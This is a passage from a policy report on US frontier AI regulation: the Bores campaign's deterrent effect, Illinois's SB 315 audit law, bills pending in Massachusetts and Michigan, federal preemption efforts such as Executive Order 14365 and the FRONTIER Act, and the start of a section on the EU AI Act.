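The campaign may have been useful to Leading the Future whether or not it won the seat. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that these groups are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". In his view, Leading the Future is warning legislators that it will target anyone who pushes for AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First is promising to support them. Bores also warned that the attacks would discourage other lawmakers.

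State legislators have good reason to take the warning seriously. Most could never raise $8 million to answer such a campaign, and they cannot be sure that Public First would help them. Leading the Future also has enough unspent money to pay for several more campaigns of the same size.

But the group has seldom carried out the threat. A tracker run by Citation Needed showed in July 2026 that the group had spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. That matches what it spent against Bores, so all or nearly all of its negative spending had targeted him.

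His case also showed that an attack can help its target. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Encode AI campaigns for safety laws, so Calvin is not neutral, and Public First's millions must have helped Bores too. Still, the campaign made Bores nationally known, and he came within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Fiefia's primary victory in Utah the same day is also evidence against deterrence.

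Any deterrent effect from Leading the Future is hard to measure because it would consist mainly of bills that legislators never introduce. It did not stop every state, since Illinois enacted its own frontier law in 2026. It also cannot explain much of the scarcity of such laws at the end of 2025, because most state legislatures had already finished their work for the year when the group launched in August 2025.

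## Illinois's SB 315 and bills pending elsewhere

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Most of its text follows California's SB 53. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of the largest developers, a requirement that legislators had deleted from both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before passing them.

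### How the bill passed

Illinois legislators considered competing proposals in the spring of 2026. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with child protection rules, much like Utah's HB 286.

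About a month later, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which has no liability shield. The act leaves existing rights and remedies in place, though it gives individuals no new right to sue.

OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 looked like a reversal because the company had opposed SB 1047 and SB 53 in California. Bordelon (2026), in the Politico article *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, reports that California and New York passed their laws after substantial input from OpenAI's lobbyists, and that the results largely reflect the company's preferences. OpenAI already had to comply with SB 53, so most of SB 315 would require little extra of it. Its support for audits was harder to predict. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had clashed with the company over California's law, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised.

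The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 22 May, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, and the House passed it unanimously a few days later. Pritzker immediately promised to sign it, whereas the governors of California, New York and Connecticut had stopped or weakened similar proposals. At the signing, he said that Congress and the president should be passing such laws, but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). All five senators who voted against the bill were Republicans, but most Republican legislators supported it, even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers.

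### The three frontier laws compared

The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* with California's law and New York's amended one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also compares the three.

| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same | Same |
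| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow; describe how the developer "approaches" each subject | Publish and follow; describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk | Publish and follow; California's wording |
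| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who handle the risk of serious incidents | No provisions | Protects the same employees, and anyone on staff who reports a violation |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
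| State duties a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | All, if the federal standard includes audits |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |

Illinois's later date for the framework makes little practical difference, because the same companies already have to publish one in California.

SB 315 protects more whistleblowers than California's SB 53 does. It adds violations of the act to Illinois's general whistleblower statute, which covers all employees. That statute already protected anyone who warned the government of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the employer had broken no rule. Illinois law may therefore protect an engineer outside the safety team who discovers such a danger, where SB 53 would not, though probably only if the engineer works in Illinois.

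SB 315 defines a reportable incident as California does, so it probably would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack of July 2026.

### The annual audit

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies.

Illinois does not license these auditors or keep a list of approved ones. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm with that experience could qualify. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the act does not define a financial interest, so it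 is unclear whether, for example, a firm that also sells the developer consulting services could serve as its auditor.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking.

Under SB 315, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on its framework, transparency reports and other disclosures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to test a model or decide whether it is safe to release. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the audits more broadly, as examining "model risks and mitigations".

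A company that promises only an executive review before each release could hold the review, release a model that helps novices make a pathogen, and still pass the audit. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, acknowledged to Dougherty that a company could keep every promise in its framework and still release something risky. He said outside evaluation of the models themselves should come next.

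The audit would be more useful in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's risk tiers, because an auditor could check the company's records. The audit report must describe any material departure from the rules, give the reasons for it and recommend improvements.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. The attorney general could presumably obtain the full version in a lawsuit, since the developer must keep it while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

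A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. A critical audit report carries no penalty in itself, but it could help the attorney general prove that a developer had broken its own framework.

### Whether there are enough auditors

TechNet, a technology industry group, told legislators that the act would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Specialists in AI evaluation share some of this concern. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with AI companies' own staff and contractors. The paper warns that evaluators who share the developers' social circles and ideas about risk may examine those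 developers less critically.

The shortage is probably less serious for SB 315 than for laws that require outsiders to test models. Checking whether a company followed its written procedures resembles ordinary compliance work, and few companies need an audit. Only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold in mid-2026, according to Crowell, although analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the field had about a year and a half after the bill passed to develop the expertise. Connecticut's pilot programme, which can approve up to five verification organisations, and California's voluntary approval scheme may also help.

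Independent auditors may be harder to find than technically skilled ones, because many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026 to create an evaluation business. If the deal gives either company a financial interest in the other, Accenture could not audit Anthropic under the Illinois act.

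### Using a federal standard instead

All three laws let developers satisfy some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Under the procedure described in Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's rules or stricter. The developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard, and complying with it satisfies the corresponding state duties. A developer that breaks the federal standard violates state law, so the state can still sue.

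If Congress required developers to report serious incidents to a federal agency within 48 hours, or 24 if lives were at risk, and did nothing else, California and New York could accept those reports in place of state ones, provided the definitions matched. Illinois could not, because it accepts only a federal standard that also addresses catastrophic risk and requires audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal standard that met all these conditions could replace every duty in SB 315, but developers would still have to follow California's and New York's rules on safety frameworks.

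In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer urged Governor Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules through federal or international frameworks (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The clause in SB 53 is narrower, covering only federal standards and only incident reports.

Morrison Foerster argues that these clauses could help the state laws survive future federal regulation. Courts sometimes hold that a federal law overrides a state law because the two conflict, even if Congress never said so. The clauses reduce the potential for conflict, but they would not protect the state laws if Congress explicitly overrode those laws.

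### "Reverse federalism"

Chris Lehane uses the term "reverse federalism" for OpenAI's plan to have states set the national rule while Congress is deadlocked. He told Bordelon that the company wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". He modelled the plan on privacy law, where technology lobbyists secured nearly identical statutes in many states. Privacy advocates widely regarded those statutes as gifts to the industry, mainly because people could not sue over violations.

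In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane wrote that state laws should all require published safety frameworks and risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He preferred a federal law but argued that matching state laws could serve the same purpose until Congress passed one.

The plan can work because developers usually offer the same model throughout the country. According to Crowell, the three laws apply to any developer whose models are available in those states, wherever the company is based. A developer that wanted to avoid the laws would have to give up a large share of the market. Dougherty reports that legislators estimate the three states have about 20 per cent of the US population but 40 per cent of its AI market.

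Other states therefore gain little by copying these laws, as Lapowsky argued about New York's. If Ohio enacted SB 53 word for word, its attorney general could sue and the state would receive its own incident reports. But Ohioans can already read the published documents online. Copying Colorado's original AI Act would have had a larger effect, because that law protected only Colorado residents.

California's law alone has applied to nearly all the large American frontier developers since January 2026, so the number of state laws is a poor measure of how many developers have safety duties. Passing the same law in more states would still not cover models below its computing threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below that threshold, although federal testing had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models.

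Some legislators may have decided to leave frontier AI to California, but that cannot explain much of why so few states imposed cross-sector safety duties on AI developers in 2025, because most legislatures had finished for the year before Newsom signed SB 53.

### Enforcement and local control

Relying on a few states leaves enforcement to a few attorneys general. If California's attorney general declines to pursue the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI, no other state can enforce SB 53 instead. New York and Illinois will be able to enforce only their own versions, starting in 2027. More states with the same law would provide more chances of enforcement and leave some protection in place if a court struck down one state's law or its legislature repealed it.

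Other states may also lack information that developers do not publish. SB 315 exempts incident reports from the open-records law and lets officials share them with the federal government and Illinois agencies. It does not mention sharing them with other states, so Ohio's emergency services might never see a report that Illinois received.

Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, also object that California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are trying to "impose their will on the rest of the country". Texans cannot vote for the Illinois legislators who decide what audits a national company must undergo, even though the company may pass on some of the cost to its Texan customers. This is a reasonable democratic objection, but it applies to many state rules on products sold nationally, and one audit a year probably costs little for companies with more than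 $500 million in revenue. SB 315 also limits local control by forbidding Illinois cities to regulate frontier models.

Reverse federalism could also discourage states from adopting stronger rules. Lehane warned against "policy creep" and wrote that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Yet Illinois's audit requirement, which goes beyond the shared text, can increase transparency across the country because developers must publish the results.

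### Massachusetts and Michigan

Massachusetts's stand-alone frontier AI bill, S 2630, has not become law, but on 24 July 2026 the state Senate included AI rules in a $575 million economic development package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

The Senate's rules would require both compliance audits and independent evaluations of the models. An amendment published by the Massachusetts Legislature would require each large developer to get an outside evaluation at least every 120 days. The evaluator would assess each type of catastrophic risk, considering what the models can do and how well the safeguards work, and examine how far the models could automate AI research. The evaluator would therefore have to consider the danger of the model that helps novices make a pathogen, even if the developer had followed its framework.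 This would fill the gap that Wisor identified in Illinois, but each developer would need about three technical evaluations a year, and the field has few independent experts.

Anthropic supports the Massachusetts rules, while OpenAI and Google oppose them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI told legislators in August that "fragmented oversight" would have bad results and suggested an annual audit like Illinois's. The company had opposed California's frontier bill in 2025, but it was now recommending Illinois's law, the strictest of the three state laws, as an alternative to the even stricter Massachusetts rules.

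The Massachusetts House passed its version of the package 148 to 2 on 8 July, without any frontier AI rules. Negotiators from both chambers, including Senator Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. They had not reached agreement by early December, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). The package will die unless both chambers pass a common version by 5 January 2027, and that version could leave out the AI rules.

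Michigan's HB 4668 has made less progress. Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative, introduced it in June 2025. The bill would require large developers to write safety plans, protect whistleblowers and hire outside auditors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025). A committee approved the bill that September, but LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* shows no vote by the full House. The House sent the bill to the Communications and Technology Committee in March 2026, and it will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the two-year session ends.

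## The federal government: no general law, and attempts to override the states

Congress has never passed a law that requires AI developers in general to assess, reduce or report harm, and it has not stopped the states from passing such laws. Since May 2025 the Trump administration and members of both parties in Congress have tried to override state AI laws in seven main ways. None of these attempts had cancelled a state law by early December 2026.

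### What federal law asks of developers

Existing federal statutes apply to AI much as they apply to other products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company that deceives customers about its chatbot, and employment law covers an employer that screens applicants with software. Congress has added a few narrow rules, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. None of these laws requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

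President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to a general safety duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some power over industry for national defence. Developers training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their plans, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. California's legislators later adopted the 10^26 threshold. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), describes Biden's approach as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

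The federal government now relies on voluntary testing. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, test their new models. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers' legal duties to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents still come from the states.

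### The moratorium of 2025

The first attempt at preemption would have blocked state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Colorado, for example, could not have enforced its AI Act against a firm selling a hiring tool there until 2035.

Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, whereas most other bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. But Senate rules restrict such bills to taxing and spending. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, so that a state could have kept regulating AI by refusing the money.

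Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, briefly agreed to a shorter, five-year version of the moratorium and then moved to delete it. The Senate deleted it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz voted for deletion once he had lost. Blackburn has since proposed a bill that, according to her office's summary, would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but would give those developers federal duties to write safety protocols and publish transparency reports.

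House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time by seeking to add preemption to the defence bill. Members often try to attach unrelated proposals to that bill because Congress passes it every year. Members of both parties opposed preemption, and the leaders left it out in early December. A few days later, Trump acted without Congress.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. According to the order, 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and some states regulate beyond their borders. It also claims that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination may force models to produce false results. It directs federal agencies to address these problems.

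By June 2026, the Justice Department was the only agency that had met its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the delays had raised doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through.

| Instruction | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department creates a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
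| Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Not published by June |
| Commerce Department makes states with listed laws ineligible for leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | No such notice by June |
| FTC explains when federal law overrides state rules on AI outputs | 11 March 2026 | Draft statement on 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | No deadline until the list appears |
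| White House advisers recommend a federal law | None | Framework on 20 March |

The order does not define "onerous". It says only that the Commerce Department's list must include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The second category could cover any of the frontier laws because all of them require disclosure.

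The broadband money comes from BEAD, a $42.45 billion programme to extend high-speed internet. The order targets non-deployment funds, the money a state has left after paying for construction. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) put the delayed money at about $20 billion in June, when the head of the NTIA, which runs the programme, promised guidance that summer. By early September the NTIA had issued a new policy notice, but more guidance was not coming soon (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of that month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all their funds (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

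The order also uses other federal grants to put pressure on states. If a state has an AI law that conflicts with the administration's policy, agencies must consider whether to require the state to promise not to enforce that law while it receives grant money.

### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Federal law here means the Constitution itself, federal statutes, treaties, and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It could override a state statute only if the Constitution or Congress had given the president that power, and no federal statute gives him general power over state AI laws.

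Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, wrote within days of the signing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The administration largely concedes this in the order by saying that it must work with Congress on a national standard that forbids conflicting state laws.

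The Commerce Department's list would not cancel a law either. *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the Justice Department would have to sue and win an injunction, which could take months or years. Companies would have to keep complying in the meantime. The Justice Department has so far joined one such case, xAI's suit against Colorado, and the state replaced its law before any court ruled.

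Withholding money is also legally risky. Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, but the Supreme Court requires them to be clear and related to the grant's purpose, and a president cannot add conditions that Congress has not authorised. The order tells the Commerce Department to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects. That connection looks weak, since a law on reporting AI incidents does not make it harder to lay cable. The order applies the broadband condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and that law might not allow much withholding.

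### What the commerce clause forbids

The order's main constitutional argument is that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. The commerce clause lets Congress regulate trade among the states, and Congress could use that power to override state AI laws. It is less clear what the clause forbids states from doing when Congress has not acted, because the text does not mention that situation.

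The Supreme Court has inferred two main limits. A state may not favour its own businesses over competitors from other states. It may usually impose rules that treat both alike, but a court can strike down such a rule if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

In *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, the 2023 case that xAI had to address in its suit, farmers challenged a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Almost all the affected farms were in other states, so California was in effect setting conditions for farmers who could not vote there. The Court still rejected the challenge, saying that practical effects outside the state do not automatically make a law invalid. The justices disagreed, however, about how courts should weigh a law's burdens against its benefits.

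Like the pork law, California's SB 53 does not favour local firms. A developer in Texas that offers its models to Californians has the same duties as one in San Francisco. The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which the cost of writing a safety framework is small. The Justice Department would probably struggle to show that this burden clearly exceeds the benefit of learning about catastrophic risks.

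The federal government's case would be stronger against state rules on conduct that takes place entirely outside the state. New York's RAISE Act, for example, will require large developers to report on the risks of models they use only internally. A company based in California might run such a model in a Texas data centre. New York could reply that a cyberattack or an engineered disease would reach its residents wherever the model was running. No court has yet decided how the commerce clause applies to a state law on frontier AI.

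### The White House framework and the FTC's proposal

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that the executive order had called for. The framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" by the end of the year. According to the law firm Proskauer, it covers child safety, copyright, liability protections and the preemption of state laws. It has no legal force. The order barred the framework from proposing to preempt lawful state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

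The FTC's proposal relies on an existing statute, the FTC Act, which forbids companies to deceive consumers. On 1 July the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI accuracy. Under the theory in Trump's order, the federal ban on deception overrides a state law that makes a developer alter a model's truthful output, because such a law forces the developer to deceive people. Broadband Breakfast reports that the draft statement treats federal law as implicitly overriding a statute such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

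Suppose a lender's software predicts which borrowers will default and gives one ethnic group lower scores on average. If the developer adjusts the scores to close the gap, some might become less accurate, which could count as deception under this theory. But Colorado's original act required reasonable care, not equal scores. The developer might have met that duty by removing faulty data, which would make the scores more accurate. It could also have told the lender about any adjustment.

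EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement announces how an agency reads a statute, and a court can disagree. The proposed statement uses Colorado's AI Act as an example, but Colorado had already replaced that law in May. The proposal would barely affect the frontier laws, which do not require developers to change what their models output. It had not been adopted by the end of November 2026.

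### The House bill

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most detailed plan to combine preemption with safety duties came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft published on 4 June, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. It would have overridden California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of its SB 942, on labelling. Federal rules would also have replaced the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

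Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have imposed federal duties on developers in return for preemption. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, compares the draft's transparency and incident reporting rules to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the draft's rules, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure", in the words of the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation still called preemption a "generational mistake", because it would have made the existing state rules a maximum instead of a minimum.

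On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from the earlier draft. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
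| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending within 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending within 36 months | Hire a federally licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is in several respects stricter than any state's frontier law. A very large developer's assessor would have to judge the safeguards themselves, whereas an Illinois auditor checks compliance. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Assessors could reasonably reach different answers, because there is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of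 a pandemic.

The bill also counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which California's definition does not cover.

The strongest provision would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. Renewal would require a new finding. Developers could challenge an order in court, and violating one could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. No state law in force gives officials this power.

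The FRONTIER Act is weaker in other ways. The June draft protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill gives them no way to report a violation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The bill also lets officials raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

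As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk transparency, independent audits or incident reporting. According to Trahan's summary, this clause targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. But a court could read the word "new" as protecting existing laws. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors and enforce general laws, so Colorado's rules on automated hiring decisions would mostly survive.

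Trahan revised this approach two weeks after the November 2026 elections. In an updated summary dated 19 November, she proposed "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal act and override weaker ones. Massachusetts could then require an outside evaluation every 120 days, as its Senate has proposed, while the federal incident definition would probably replace California's narrower one. It could be difficult to decide which laws are more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline, for instance, might be stricter than the federal rule, but its list of reportable incidents is shorter. Trahan said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service, but she had not released it by 29 November.

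### The Senate draft and the new Congress

In September 2026 Senate negotiators were considering a bill with a duty much like the one in the California bill Newsom had vetoed. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides and two other people familiar with the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

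Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The main dispute was over who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The negotiators published no text, so it is unknown how much state law the bill would override.

The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the session after the election. H.R. 9925 and any Senate bill will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though members can reintroduce them.

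Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. He has asked for a law that forbids conflicting state rules, whereas a federal floor would leave stricter state rules in place.

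### The "patchwork" argument

Supporters of a single national rule point out that a developer usually trains a general-purpose model once and offers it across the country. If two states required different safeguards, the developer would have to build in both, maintain separate versions or leave one of the markets. The strictest state's rule could therefore determine what people in other states get. According to S&P Global, two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, complained that the RAISE Act positioned New York as a "de facto national regulator".

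Compliance is also a heavier burden for small companies because much of its cost is fixed. A ten-person firm has to pay a lawyer to check whether a state's definitions cover its product, even if they don't, and then do the same for other states. Supporters of preemption also argue that these costs slow American companies in their competition with China. In a letter published by the Office of Congressman Gabe Evans, the two members warned that the United States risked ceding "global AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party".

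The chief economist of CCIA, a technology industry association, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate holds only if state laws would slow the use of AI across the economy, but no cross-sector law with safety duties was in force at the end of 2025.

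The frontier laws also place little burden on start-ups. Their main duties apply only to very large companies, and their texts are converging on California's, which the House draft of June 2026 also resembled. The remaining differences, such as a 72-hour reporting deadline instead of 15 days, create some extra work for lawyers but don't require a different model for each state. A company that meets the shorter deadline also meets the longer one.

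The argument is stronger for laws on high-risk systems. Colorado's original act, Virginia's vetoed bill and Texas's law would each have applied a different test to the same hiring tool. A small software vendor selling to employers in all three states would have had good reason to want a single test. But Virginia never enacted its bill and Colorado never enforced its act, so the vendor's difficulty was mostly uncertainty about what states might do next.

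Preemption would also leave some differences between state laws in place. Chatbots are among the most common subjects of state AI laws that bind private companies, and many of those laws protect children. In his order, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding child safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act would also preserve them. A start-up selling a companion chatbot would still have to check each state's rules.

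Competition with China is a better argument for light rules than for federal ones. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do not let officials stop a release, but the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would. A national law could therefore delay American models more than the state laws do. That delay could be worthwhile, but the law's supporters would have to defend it on safety grounds.

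The simplest reply to the patchwork argument is that Congress can create a national standard whenever it can agree on one. The moratorium would have produced uniformity by leaving developers with no general safety duties. Many state legislators who opposed it might have accepted a federal law that served the same purpose as their own laws.

### Whether the threat to funds changed state decisions

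The threat to withhold broadband money probably affected some legislatures in 2026. Fear of losing it came up in Virginia, where several AI bills failed, and in Missouri, where two Republican senators held up a liability bill. Either state might have rejected the bills anyway.

Other states went ahead with their laws. Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump issued his order, and Illinois and Connecticut passed theirs in 2026. In a letter of 7 May, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, warning that it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed the bill, which by then no longer contained the duties he had resisted. Colorado did repeal the law that the order had singled out, but its leaders had been trying to rewrite that law since 2024.

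The Commerce Department's delay in publishing its list may have made the threat more effective. A legislator considering a bill in the spring of 2026 could not know whether it would count as onerous or how much money the state would lose. Once the department names specific laws, other states will know better what they can safely pass, and the named states will have something specific to challenge in court.

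Trump signed the executive order after most legislatures had finished for the year, so its threat came too late to explain why states had so few safety laws at the end of 2025. The moratorium is a more plausible influence, because Congress was debating it in May and June 2025, when several legislatures were still in session. Yet the Texas and New York legislatures passed AI bills during that debate. Glenn Youngkin had vetoed Virginia's bill two months before the House voted for the moratorium, and Lamont had first threatened to veto Connecticut's in 2024.

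## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union (EU) adopted a general AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, while Congress has yet to agree on one. The Act applies across industries in all 27 member states. Since 2 August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce their risks, although the EU's regulator could not yet fine developers for breaking the rules at the end of that year. No American state had a comparable duty in force at that time.

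### Bans, high-risk systems and general-purpose models

The act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, describes their targets as manipulation, exploitation, social control and surveillance.

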